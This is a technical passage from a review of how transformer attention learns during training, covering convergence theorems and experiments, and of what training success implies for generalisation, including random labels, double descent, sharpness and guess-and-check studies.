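A network with three weights shows why three interacting parts take much longer to start learning than two. With loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(abc - 1)^2$, the slope for each weight contains the product of the other two. If all three start at 0.01, gradient descent with very small steps takes about 98 units of time to bring them to 0.5. If $c$ is already 1, the other two take about 4 units. If $b$ and $c$ are both 1, the remaining weight takes 0.7 units, with no plateau.

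The three parts respond to different features of the data. Adding characters slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while adding labels slowed copying but not matching. Either change delayed the drop in the full network.

Extra heads made the drop in loss come sooner. The full network had eight heads in its second layer, and any one of them could learn the task alone, but it took longer. Removing the strongest head from the trained network lowered accuracy by one percentage point, because the other heads compensated. One head was enough to represent the answer, so the extra heads helped by speeding up the search for it.

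### Repetition shortens the wait

Zucchet and colleagues found two kinds of repetition that help a model learn to attend to the relevant token. One is repetition within a sequence, as when a name recurs throughout a news story. If the relevant token occurs $B$ times, uniform attention already gives it $B$ times as much weight, and the wait before their simple model learns to attend to it shrinks by almost the same factor.

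The other kind is repetition across the training data. Suppose the relevant token is the same vector in a fraction $p$ of the sequences. The output matrix quickly learns the answer for that vector, which draws attention to the right position, and the focused attention then speeds up learning for every other vector. The wait falls by a factor of about $\sqrt{p^2 d + (1-p)^2}$. For vectors with 64 entries and $p = ½$, the factor is about 4, even though the test used sequences without repetition.

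Zucchet and colleagues trained a transformer on a task that required it to form an induction head. The network read pairs of symbols followed by one symbol from an earlier pair, and had to recall that symbol's partner. Repetition within the sequence made this ability appear up to four times sooner, and repetition across sequences up to twice as soon. Doubling the number of pairs made the ability take almost five times longer to appear. They suspect that this steep rise occurs because attention has to sharpen in two layers at once.

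Too much repetition harmed the result. When the symbol to be looked up occurred several times in the sequence, the network could succeed by picking the most frequent partner, but this failed on sequences without repeats. Diverse data also gave faster learning than repetitive data in the long run. Repetition helps when it makes the relevant token stand out from the others. It could not do this in the failed copying runs, where every word was equally common.

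### Does language supply the steps?

In the tasks where attention learned quickly, the model first learned an easier signal (a word count, a single informative symbol or a frequently repeated vector), which gave the attention scores their initial direction. Whether text contains such signals depends on the properties of language rather than on attention.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed a two-layer attention-only model with three million weights as it learned from ordinary text. They divided training into stages using a measure of how flat the loss landscape is around the current weights, then looked at what changed in each stage.

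| Training steps | Fall in loss | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | 2.33 | which token tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | 1.22 | common longer sequences, and use of position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | 0.18 | previous-token heads |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | 0.40 | induction heads |
| 17,000 to 50,000 | 0.34 | no clear change found |

Nearly four-fifths of the improvement came before the previous-token heads formed. These stages come from one training run, but runs from other random starts went through similar ones. The heads formed one after another, whereas the two layers in Zucchet and colleagues' artificial recall task sharpened together. This is probably because a previous-token head is useful by itself in text, where two preceding words predict the next one better than a single word does. In the recall task, it has no use until the induction head exists.

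Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, showed mathematically what gets attention started on real text. Beginning with very small weights, their attention-only model builds up its parts in order:

- The output weights grow in proportion to the number of steps. They record which word follows which, such as "truck" after "red".
- The value weights grow as the square of the number of steps. They combine those pairs with looser associations, such as "pond" appearing somewhere before "fish".
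- The query-key weights grow roughly as the fourth power. They direct attention to words that help predict the next one, given what the values and outputs have learned.

Every part comes from word statistics that any large body of text contains. For a three-layer model with sequences of 200 tokens and a learning rate of 0.005, the proof's guarantee covers only about five training steps. The proof also replaces the separate query and key matrices with a single matrix, which removes the saddle point that their product creates.

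Im and colleagues also trained such a model on simple children's stories at a higher learning rate. After 30 passes through the data, its weights still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the predicted weights. They then tested Pythia-1.4B, which has separate queries and keys as well as feed-forward layers. Early in training, its weights agreed strongly with the predictions everywhere except in the first layer's attention. The agreement weakened as training went on, starting in the earlier layers.

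This suggests that the steps result from the nature of language rather than from luck. Words differ in meaning and grammar, so nearly every word changes the odds of the words around it, and a model that averages over a whole passage can still pick up some of this information. In an artificial language, each word might reveal nothing until it was combined with several others, as with parity. The averages would then be uninformative, and training would have no signal for adjusting the attention scores. None of these studies tested this directly by training a model on real text with its simple word statistics removed.

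Language as a whole can provide intermediate steps for learning even when particular skills within it do not. Gopalani and Hu's transformer learned to add numbers of up to four digits by first predicting the leading digit of the sum, which is always 0 or 1, and then stalled before it could produce the rest. Language-model training data also include arithmetic, and the word statistics that help attention patterns start to form in ordinary sentences help much less with the middle digits of a sum.

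## What has been proved about training attention

Experiments on attention patterns suggest that a layer learns where to attend when the data contain an easier signal that it can learn first. A proof could guarantee this, but every proof so far simplifies the layer, the data or the training method. These simplifications determine whether a theorem explains how attention is learned or only how the weights around it are learned.

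### One relevant token in an unknown place

*Attention layers provably solve single-location regression*, by Marion, Berthier and colleagues, gives the clearest case. In its task, one token in a sequence determines the answer, and that token's position changes from input to input. For example, a single word near the end of a text might reveal the writer's mood.

Each input has $L$ tokens, which are vectors of $d$ random numbers. All but one come from a bell curve centred on zero. The relevant token sits at a random position $J$ and is centred on $\sqrt{d/2}\,k^*$, and the answer is

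$$y = X_J \cdot v^* + \text{noise}.$$

The directions $k^*$ and $v^*$ are unknown perpendicular unit vectors. $k^*$ marks the relevant token, and $v^*$ determines what to read from it. If the relevant token's entries have variance ½ around their centre, all tokens have the same average squared length, so the relevant one can't be identified by comparing lengths.

Linear regression fails because it has to give each position a fixed weight, while the relevant token is equally likely to be anywhere. Without noise, always guessing zero gives a mean squared error of 0.5. The best linear rule reaches 0.474 with ten tokens and 0.495 with fifty, so its advantage disappears as the sequence grows.

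Someone who knew the two directions could multiply each token by $k^*$, pick the token with the largest result and multiply it by $v^*$. As with hard attention, the picking step has no useful slope, so the natural replacement is a softmax. For the proof, Marion and colleagues replaced the softmax as well. They used erf, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and applied it to each token separately:

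$$f(X) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathrm{erf}(\lambda\, X_\ell \cdot k)\,(X_\ell \cdot v).$$

Training adjusts the vectors $k$ and $v$, and $\lambda$ sets how sharply the layer distinguishes the relevant token from the others. With ten tokens of 400 entries each, $\lambda = 0.1$, and $k$ and $v$ pointing in the correct directions, the relevant token gets a weight of about 0.95 and the others get weights of around ±0.11. The error is about 0.11, and it goes to zero as the number of entries per token grows if $\lambda$ shrinks at a suitable rate.

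### What gradient descent finds

The theorem covers gradient descent on the exact loss, averaged over all possible inputs, with $k$ and $v$ rescaled to length 1 after every step. It also restricts the starting point: $k$ must be perpendicular to $v^*$, $v$ to $k^*$, and $k$ to $v$. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Training that starts in this restricted set stays in it. There the loss depends on only two numbers, $\kappa = k \cdot k^*$ and $\nu = v \cdot v^*$, which measure how well each vector has lined up with its target.
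2. With small enough steps the loss always falls, and training can settle at only five points. The two with $\kappa = \nu = \pm 1$ are global minima, the two with opposite signs are maxima, and $\kappa = \nu = 0$ is a saddle.
3. The saddle has an escape direction, so only a set of starting points with zero volume leads to it or to a maximum. From all other starting points, training finds both directions, up to a shared change of sign that doesn't affect the output.

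The saddle works like the one in the two-weight network, with $\kappa$ and $\nu$ in place of the weights.

Choosing a starting point in the restricted set requires knowing the answer, but a random start lies close to the set because random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular. In 30 runs from random starting vectors with 400 entries, training recovered both directions within about 100,000 steps. $\lambda$ had to decrease during training, because training with a constant $\lambda$ did not succeed reliably. In these runs $v$ lined up much faster than $k$, so the layer learned what to read before where to look, as the output weights did in the symbol-detecting network.

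### The same task with a real softmax

Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, put the softmax back and found that it suits this task exactly. Let $\chi_\ell$ be the product of token $\ell$ with $k^*$, suitably scaled, and let the relevant token's $\chi$ be higher than the others' by $\sqrt{\nu}$ on average, where $\nu$ now stands for the strength of the signal. Given the tokens, the probability that token $\ell$ is the relevant one is

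$$\frac{e^{\sqrt{\nu}\,\chi_\ell}}{\sum_j e^{\sqrt{\nu}\,\chi_j}},$$

which is a softmax. The prediction with the lowest squared error averages the tokens' products with $v^*$, weighted by these probabilities. A softmax layer with the right $k$ and $v$ computes precisely this average, so no other method can beat it.

Linear attention, which uses the weight $1 + \chi_\ell$ instead, cannot match it. On a scale where always guessing zero gives an error of 1, its lowest error is

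$$\frac{L(L-1)}{L^2 + \nu(L-1)}.$$

With ten tokens and $\nu = 15$, this is 0.38. It falls only in proportion to $1/\nu$ as the signal gets stronger, while the softmax error falls exponentially. The gap is wider if the relevant token is always the one with the highest $\chi$. In a sequence of 1,000 tokens, linear attention then still has an error of about 0.99, while softmax can reach zero.

The softmax also makes it easier to start learning. With erf, or with linear attention that lacks the constant 1, positive and negative weights cancel on average, so the slopes for both directions vanish at a random start in high dimensions. Softmax weights are always positive, so even an untrained layer passes on some of the relevant token, and training moves $v$ in a useful direction from the first step.

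Duranthon and colleagues proved that a softmax layer can reach the lowest possible error, but they did not prove that gradient descent achieves this. The loss has other local minima away from the restricted set. In simulations, training that started near the set stayed near it. For finite training sets they relied on the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. Searches from random starting points ended at the errors the method predicted, and softmax did better than linear attention in every setting they tried.

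### Theorems that depend on size

Other theorems make no assumption about a relevant token. They extend the proofs for very wide networks, and most require more weights than training examples.

Yongtao Wu and colleagues proved in 2023 that gradient descent brings a shallow softmax transformer to zero training loss at an exponential rate, according to *Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026). The proof requires a width that grows as the square of the number of examples, and it relies on token vectors with at least as many entries as there are examples.

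Bingqing Song and colleagues showed in 2024 that, with suitable starting weights, training the queries, keys and values together works, and so does training only the values. Training only the values is close to ordinary regression, because the output of an attention layer is linear in its values when the attention weights stay fixed. They also showed that training only the queries is guaranteed to work if the attention weights come from a Gaussian function of the distance between query and key. This guarantee does not hold for a softmax, because a softmax can create spurious minima.

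*On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a more complete layer, with one attention head, a feed-forward part and skip (residual) connections. All six weight matrices are trained. If the initial loss is below a threshold that depends on the starting weights, the loss shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step. The theorem is therefore local, and the paper does not show how to find starting weights that meet this condition.

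The guarantee comes from the feed-forward part. The training speed it guarantees depends on the smallest singular value of the matrix of feed-forward activations, which has one row per training token. If that value is zero, some pattern of errors has no effect on the feed-forward output weights. To rule this out, the layer needs at least as many units as the training set has tokens. The theorem only requires that attention not degrade these activations, and it would hold even if attention never learned which tokens to attend to.

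The theorem does give skip connections a precise role. The convergence rate also depends on

$$\frac{\sigma_{\min}(Z)^2}{\|Z\|},$$

where $Z$ is what the feed-forward part receives, $\|Z\|$ is its largest singular value and $\sigma_{\min}(Z)$ is its smallest. Uniform attention gives every token the same output, so without a skip connection $Z$ has rank one, the ratio is zero and the guaranteed progress stops. Adding the original tokens restores the rank. On weather data, Qin and colleagues measured a ratio of about $10^{-13}$ without a skip connection, 0.32 with one at half strength and 0.56 at full strength, and training sped up in the same order.

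They also cut GPT-2 down to its first 2, 6 or 10 layers and trained it further to classify the sentiment of sentences. The versions without skip connections had higher training error. This is weaker evidence, because the starting weights came from a model trained with skip connections.

### Many heads that barely move

Arda and colleagues needed far less width. Their network has $m$ attention heads, each followed by a single unit, and it multiplies the sum of the units' outputs by $1/\sqrt{m}$. The width needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples $n$.

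The improvement comes from assuming that the target is a function that the tangent kernel of infinitely many random heads can represent, whereas the older proofs allow almost any labels. The finite network approximates this function by an average over $m$ random heads, with an error of roughly $1/\sqrt{m}$. Bounding the error on all $n$ examples at once adds only a factor of about $\sqrt{\log n}$.

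The bound still calls for a very large number of heads when token vectors are long. One of its terms is about $\sqrt{d^3/m}$, where $d$ is the length of a token vector and $m$ is the number of heads. Ignoring constants, token vectors with 1,000 entries and an error of 0.1 would take around $10^{11}$ heads.

The bound does not get worse for longer sequences, because the gradient for a head's attention matrix contains the attention-weighted spread of the tokens, which cannot exceed 1 if every token vector has length at most 1. In recurrent networks, the corresponding bound can grow exponentially with sequence length. Zucchet and colleagues found waiting times proportional to sequence length, and the assumption about the target probably explains this apparent conflict. Random heads spread their attention over many tokens, so a target function that depends on one token among thousands is hard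 to build from them, and the constants in the bound would be large.

The attention patterns of these heads hardly change during training. After every step, the algorithm moves any weights that are more than $\rho/\sqrt{m}$ from their starting values back to within that distance. In Arda and colleagues' teacher-student experiments, $\rho$ was 3, and the largest network had 256 heads with 8-by-8 attention matrices. Each matrix could therefore move by at most 0.19, about 2 per cent of its initial size. This is lazy training applied to attention. The small changes add to what the network can learn, but no head goes from spreading its attention across tokens to concentrating it on one.

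### Theorems in which attention moves

*Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where attention moves without limit during training. The teacher multiplies each token by a fixed matrix and then, for every output position, averages the results over $K$ particular positions. Convolution followed by average pooling, a standard step in image networks, has this form.

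The student is a single attention layer whose scores depend only on the tokens' positions, and all its weights start at zero. On random inputs, the symmetry of the problem keeps the weights in a simple pattern, so three numbers describe all of training. One multiplies the teacher's value matrix and tends to 1. The other two set the gap between the scores of relevant and irrelevant positions. This gap grows without bound because a softmax gives a token exactly zero weight only when the gap is infinite.

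The gap between scores grows only as the logarithm of the number of training steps. For one of 20 positions to get 99 per cent of the attention, its score must exceed the others by 7.5, and for 99.99 per cent it must exceed them by 12.2. The gradient shrinks as the attention sharpens, and after $T$ steps the remaining loss is proportional to $1/T$. Zhang and colleagues proved this rate with matching upper and lower bounds.

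At the largest learning rate the theorem allows, the number of steps needed for a given total error grows as the 6.5th power of the sequence length, so doubling the length takes about 90 times as many steps. In the theorem's setting, the relevant positions are also the same for every input, whereas in language they depend on the words.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits with a convolutional layer as the teacher. The student recovered the teacher's pooling pattern except at the edges of the images, where the patches are nearly always blank, so their values carry no signal from which the student could learn which patches to attend to.

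### Several softmax layers at once

Goel, Soltanolkotabi and Bartlett (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention*, prove convergence for any number of softmax layers trained together. They describe this as the first such result. Earlier proofs for several softmax layers assume the layers are trained one at a time.

The proof uses a property of averages over very many tokens. Suppose the tokens $x'$ come from a bell curve with covariance $\Sigma$, and token $x$ gives each of them the score $x^\top V x'$, where $V$ merges the query and key matrices. As the number of tokens grows, the softmax average approaches

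$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[x'\, e^{x^\top V x'}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{x^\top V x'}\right]} = \Sigma V^\top x.$$

The exponentials cancel, leaving an expression linear in $x$. With a value matrix $U$ and a skip connection, the layer computes $x + U\Sigma V^\top x$. Learning $U$ and $V$ then means finding two matrices with a given product, which is the two-weight problem with matrices in place of numbers.

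Goel and colleagues designed an optimiser, Hera, that rescales the weights by the covariance of each layer's input so that training follows this simpler problem. Their theorem covers a more constrained version, Hera-PSD. The excess error has two parts, neither of which gets worse with depth. One shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, and the other falls roughly as $d^4 \log n / n$ with the number of examples $n$.

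The guarantee requires a fixed output layer, a penalty that keeps the combined contribution of the earlier layers small, and a linear target whose difference from the identity is, after rescaling, a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. Because the last layer does most of the fitting, the theorem shows that extra layers do no harm but does not show that they help. The score matrix keeps a fixed size in the rescaled coordinates, and attention stays spread out enough for the softmax to act almost linearly.

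Three-layer models trained to predict a chaotic system with three variables reached an error of 0.04 with Hera, 0.27 with Hera-PSD, 1.83 with Muon and 2.22 with AdamW. Hera, the version without a theorem, did best. The training set had only 500 examples, so the test is weak evidence about large models.

The table compares the main convergence theorems.

| Theorem | What trains | What the proof relies on | Does attention move far? | Conclusion |
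|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marion and colleagues | one key and one value direction | one relevant token, a special start | yes | finds the correct directions |
| Qin and colleagues | all matrices of one layer | low initial loss, a very wide feed-forward part | no | zero training loss, exponential rate |
| Arda and colleagues | merged query-key matrices and output weights | many heads, a target suited to the kernel | no | low training loss, rate $1/\sqrt{T}$ |
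| Zhang and colleagues | values and a merged position matrix | the same relevant positions in every input | yes, without limit | recovers the teacher, rate $1/T$ |
| Goel and colleagues | values and merged query-key matrices in every layer | random tokens, a linear target, a special optimiser | in direction but not in size | lowest error, up to a term that shrinks with more data |

The proofs in the second and third rows rely on the network's extra size, and attention stays near its random start. The proofs in the other three rows need no extra weights, but they assume the data has a simple, known structure.

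### Solving tasks with random attention

Theorems can guarantee low loss without changing the attention weights, so attention may need little training. Zhong and Andreas tested this in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* by freezing all the attention and feed-forward layers of two-layer transformers at their random starting values. They trained only the token and position embeddings and the output table that turns vectors back into token predictions.

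The tasks were adding numbers modulo 199, finding the value that follows a given marker in a list, adding ten-digit numbers, and checking whether brackets balance. The table gives percentage accuracy on new examples.

| Task | Embeddings only, width 1,024 | All weights, width 1,024 | Embeddings only, width 16 | All weights, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100 | 100 | 1.3 | 97.2 |
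| Finding a marked value | 100 | 100 | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| Ten-digit addition | 100 | 100 | 26.6 | 67.5 |
| Balanced brackets | 100 | 92.3 | 87.3 | 100 |

Random layers were enough at width 1,024, but freezing them at width 16 seriously hurt performance, so here too greater size made up for leaving the layers untrained. Zhong and Andreas found that the trained embeddings steer the computation into a small set of directions in which the random layers already do something useful, and a wider network has more directions available.

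The query and key matrices were frozen in this experiment, but the attention weights could still change. Attention scores also depend on the token vectors, so training the embeddings can change which tokens each head attends to. In the marked-value task, the network developed patterns like those of induction heads by changing the token vectors.

Embedding-only training works much less well when a network has to store many facts. Given 262,144 arbitrary associations, a fully trained network of width 128 memorised 80.5 per cent of them, while the embedding-only network memorised 4.5 per cent. The embedding-only network has fewer trainable weights, but it also stored less in each, 0.4 bits compared with 2.9 in the fully trained network.

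On simple children's stories, fully trained models reached a loss of 1.35. An embedding-only model of width 512 reached 2.64, about the same as a fully trained model of width 32 with a fourteenth as many trainable weights. Its sentences were mostly grammatical but made little sense. Adding more random layers did not help.

### Why parity needs trained heads

In *Attention Learning is Needed to Efficiently Learn Parity Function*, Han and Ghoshdastidar (2025) prove a theorem about what is lost when the attention pattern cannot adapt. They consider strings of $n$ bits whose label depends on whether the number of 1s at $k$ unknown positions is odd or even.

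A transformer can represent the answer with $k$ heads. Each head attends to a different relevant position, the average over the heads determines how many of those bits are 1, and a small feed-forward part turns the count into a label. This takes $18k + 2$ numbers, or 56 for three relevant bits, however long the string is. Han and Ghoshdastidar proved that gradient descent on the heads can learn the task with a number of weights proportional to $k$. An ordinary feed-forward network needs a number of weights at least proportional to $n$.

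If the heads are frozen, the size of the output weights times the square of the number of heads must grow in proportion to the string length $n$. With output weights of a fixed size, a string 100 times as long would need ten times as many heads. This does not contradict the results of Zhong and Andreas, because the parity theorem also fixes the token vectors, so training cannot redirect attention.

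The theorem shows that few weights are needed, not that training them is easy. The feed-forward part already has its ideal values, so the heads only have to learn which positions to attend to. Each gradient is an exact average over all $2^n$ possible strings, more than a billion for 30 bits. The hardness results for parity described earlier still apply to gradient descent with realistic, noisy gradients.

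The construction has few weights, but it also needs precision. It places the positions around a circle and scores each by the cosine of its angle from the target. With 100 positions, the correct one scores only 0.002 higher than its neighbours, so the softmax must multiply the scores by several thousand to separate them.

### How far this is from a language model

The theorems that accept general data require networks too large for pretraining. By the count above, applying the result of Qin and colleagues to the 4 trillion training tokens of OLMo 2 7B would require a feed-forward layer with trillions of units. These theorems also concern training to zero loss, which pretraining cannot achieve.

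The theorems showing that attention learns which tokens to attend to avoid that problem, but they make finding the relevant token easier than it is in real text. In their setups, that token always has the same marker or the same position. In a sentence, which word is relevant depends on the word being processed, so a pronoun and a verb need different information from the same context. The theorems' random, independent tokens also lack the word associations that seem to guide attention early in training on real text.

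Several of the proofs merge the query and key matrices into one, which removes the saddle point created by multiplying them. Goel and colleagues cite work on linear attention in which the merged and separate versions followed markedly different paths during training, so a result proved for one may not hold for the other.

All the convergence proofs in the table use a squared-error loss and leave out layer normalisation, minibatch training with Adam, or both. The proof by Im and colleagues comes closer to language, since it starts from the statistics of real text, but it covers only the first few training steps.

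## What successful training does and does not say about generalisation

Most of the theorems about attention concern the loss on the training data. Generalisation means doing well on new examples from the same source, and a network can score perfectly on its training data without generalising.

### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. They then trained ordinary image networks without changing the learning rate. The table gives accuracy in per cent for networks trained without weight decay or other regularisation (techniques meant to prevent overfitting).

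| Network | Labels | Training images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 1.65 million weights | true | 100 | 85.75 |
| Convolutional, 1.65 million weights | random | 100 | 9.78 |
| Fully connected, 1.74 million weights | true | 100 | 52.39 |
| Fully connected, 1.74 million weights | random | 100 | 10.48 |

All four networks fit their training data perfectly, whereas guessing would score 10 per cent. We therefore cannot tell from the training score whether the labels meant anything or which architecture suits photographs. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a network fitted 95.2 per cent of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes.

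This rules out the explanation that networks generalise well because training can reach only simple functions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that such a limit would have left a high training error on random labels. Regularisation is not the main reason either, since weight decay and randomly cropped images raised the convolutional network's score on true labels only from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent.

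Networks fitted images of pure noise faster than real images with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because noise images differ more from one another, whereas photographs of the same kind of object look alike and are hard to label differently. The tangent kernel also predicts that noise images are faster to fit.

The network in this experiment needed several passes through the data before it began to fit the random labels. A language model that reads its text once cannot lower its average loss by memorising, except on passages that recur.

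### Double descent

The training score also can't show which of several perfectly fitting models will do best on new data. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes the classical expectation that adding weights first lowers the error on new data, then raises it as the model starts to overfit. Adding still more weights after the model fits every training example can lower that error again, a pattern called double descent.

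It already occurs in linear regression. Suppose $n$ examples have random bell-curve inputs and noisy labels, and training picks the smallest weights that fit best. With $p$ weights, label noise of variance 1 adds an expected

$$\frac{p}{n-p-1} \;\text{ if } p < n-1, \qquad \frac{n}{p-n-1} \;\text{ if } p > n+1$$

to the squared error on new data. With 100 examples, that is about 1 for 50 weights, 10 for 90 weights, 11 for 110 weights, 1 for 200 weights and 0.11 for 1,000 weights. When the two numbers are nearly equal, there is almost no choice of solution, and the weights must become very large to match the noise. With many more weights than examples, the smallest solution spreads the noise thinly over all of them.

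*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) traces double descent to at least 1989. The second descent requires more weights than training examples, so it does not explain why larger language models do better in pretraining, where tokens outnumber weights.

### Why flat regions hold more volume

If many weight settings fit the data, something must determine which one training finds. A popular argument says that it is mostly volume. Near a minimum, moving a distance $x$ along an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue $\lambda$ raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda x^2$. The loss therefore stays within $\epsilon$ of the minimum up to a distance of $\sqrt{2\epsilon/\lambda}$. Over $d$ directions, the region of low loss is an ellipsoid with volume

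$$V \propto \frac{\epsilon^{d/2}}{\sqrt{\lambda_1 \lambda_2 \cdots \lambda_d}}.$$

In many dimensions, small differences in curvature make large differences in volume. If one minimum curves 1 per cent more than another in each of 1,000 directions, the flatter one has $1.01^{500}$, or about 145, times the volume. With a million directions, the ratio is more than $10^{2160}$. A random start should therefore be much more likely to end up in a flat region.

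Solutions in flat regions might generalise better because new data give a slightly different loss surface, and a small shift raises the loss less where the surface is flat. Sareen and colleagues think the link is less direct. They argue that simple functions generalise, and that these functions also occupy wide regions because a network can use its spare units to represent them in many ways. A function that fits noisy labels needs more units, which leaves fewer spare for representing it in different ways.

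Inferring where training ends from the volume of a low-loss region is weaker than it looks, because random starting weights almost never land in such a region. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the chance that random weights would behave almost exactly like a small trained language model, Pythia 31M, at about 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. Training has to move the weights to a low-loss region, and where it ends depends on all the starting points that lead to each region, not just on the region's own size.

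Scherlis and Belrose think it is likely false that training draws networks strictly in proportion to volume. They find a weaker version reasonable, in which volume determines which low-loss region training reaches, but not the point it reaches within that region. In their measurements, networks that overfitted sat in smaller regions. The volume around a language model also shrank as the model learned useful things during training, so a small region can mean that a network has memorised noise or that it has learned a lot.

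### The same function with a different sharpness

In 2017 Laurent Dinh and colleagues pointed out that a network's sharpness can change while the function it computes stays the same. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every output the same. For example, the solutions (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) of the two-weight network differ greatly in sharpness but generalise equally well, so sharpness alone cannot determine generalisation.

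One remedy is to measure curvature relative to the size of the weights. Adaptive sharpness does this by multiplying each entry of the Hessian by the sizes of the two weights it involves, then taking the largest eigenvalue of the result. At every solution of the two-weight network, the rescaled Hessian is a 2×2 matrix of ones, whose largest eigenvalue is 2, so (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have the same adaptive sharpness.

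*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this repaired measure, adaptive sharpness, predicts test error in modern networks. Across 56 vision transformers with the same architecture, all trained on ImageNet, the correlation between adaptive sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. In several of the paper's experiments, sharper models did better on images unlike the training data. Sharpness mostly varied with training settings such as the learning rate, as expected from the edge of stability.

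Earlier studies had found that flatter networks generalise better, but mostly on small image datasets and with older architectures. The relationship can also depend on small details, such as whether the first layer has bias terms (constants added to each unit's input). When a two-layer ReLU network learns the parity of two bits, every flattest solution generalises if the first layer has no bias terms, but at least one fails on every unseen example if it does.

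### Replacing gradient descent with guessing

Removing gradient descent tests the role of volume directly. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues drew weights at random until a network classified every training example correctly, a procedure they called guess-and-check. According to the talk *Loss landscape is all you need*, the network had over 10,000 weights and learned to distinguish two kinds of image from 2 to 32 examples. Some weight settings classify all the training images correctly and all 10,000 test images wrongly, but the guessed networks did about as well on new images as networks trained by SGD.

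That comparison matched networks that had the same loss after their weights were rescaled. Peleg and Hein (2024) found in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that its result also depended on poor starting weights for SGD. They trained 2,000 networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6 per cent accuracy on new images and guessing averaged 82.8. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 per cent, while the accuracy of guessing did not change.

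The large starting weights had made the networks very confident. As soon as a network classified the 16 images correctly, its loss was tiny, the gradient nearly vanished and SGD stopped improving it. Guessing isn't affected, because rescaling a ReLU layer changes the network's confidence but not its answers. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the data, and it improved almost all of them.

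Widening the networks improved the results of SGD but not of guessing, and it did not change the chance that a random network fits the data. The benefit of width in these tests therefore came from gradient descent. Adding layers made guessed networks worse and left SGD's results the same or worse. The pattern is different in matrix factorisation, a simpler test case, where guessing provably gets worse with width and better with depth.

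Guessing becomes impossible with more data. A function chosen at random would label 600 images in ten classes correctly with a probability of $10^{-600}$. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, used a method from statistical physics instead, on networks whose weights are all +1 or −1:

1. Flip a few weights at random and measure the accuracy on training and test images.
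2. Accept the change less often if it leads to a pair of accuracies that the search has already visited many times.
3. Continue until the search visits all pairs about equally often. The strength of the penalty on each pair then shows how many networks have it.

Each run took up to 645 hours. The table gives the smallest network's accuracy on new images. The "random" columns give the most common accuracy among networks that fit all the training images.

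| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

It is not clear that gradient descent's advantage would vanish with enough data, because the largest training sets here had only 600 images and the trend depends on how the advantage is measured. Pakman and colleagues conclude that it generally shrinks as the data grow, and in percentage points it does, from 30.2 to 13.5 on digits. But the ratio of errors on digits rose. The typical random network made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

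Which gradient method is used seems to matter less than whether the network is trained with gradients or by guessing. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports that an image network generalised far better than a linear model with each of 13 training methods, two of which did not use gradients.

### Why a random solution can generalise at all

A random network that fits the data does far better than chance, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose a share $p$ of all weight settings compute the true function. A setting that is wrong on more than a share $\epsilon$ of inputs passes $n$ random training examples with a probability below $(1-\epsilon)^n$, which is less than $e^{-\epsilon n}$. On average, then, the bad settings that survive fill less than $e^{-\epsilon n}$ of weight space, while the good ones fill at least $p$. A randomly chosen survivor is probably good once

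$$n > \frac{\ln(1/p)}{\epsilon}$$

by a modest margin. The number of weights doesn't appear. What matters is how much of weight space the true function fills.

The weight settings that make a large network compute the same function as a small one can fill a surprisingly large share of all its possible settings. Suppose a network of width $w$ computes the true function, and the large network has width $W$ and depth $D$. In each layer of the large network, $w$ units can do the work of the small network. Their incoming weights must take particular values, including values near zero for signals from the other units. Because those signals then have little effect, the other units can have any incoming weights. Only about $wWD$ of the roughly $W^2D$ weights are constrained. With $w = 10$, $W = 1{,}000$ and $D = 10$, that is 100,000 out of 10 million.

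Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a theorem of this kind for ReLU networks of any depth whose weights can take any value within a fixed range. Earlier proofs mostly needed weights from a discrete set, because an exact copy of the small network has zero volume when weights vary continuously. Madhow and Wang therefore had to show that the copy still works when all its weights shift slightly, which multiplies the error bound by the depth $d$ of the small network. The error of a randomly chosen network that fits the training data is at most of order $wdWD/n$, ignoring logarithms.

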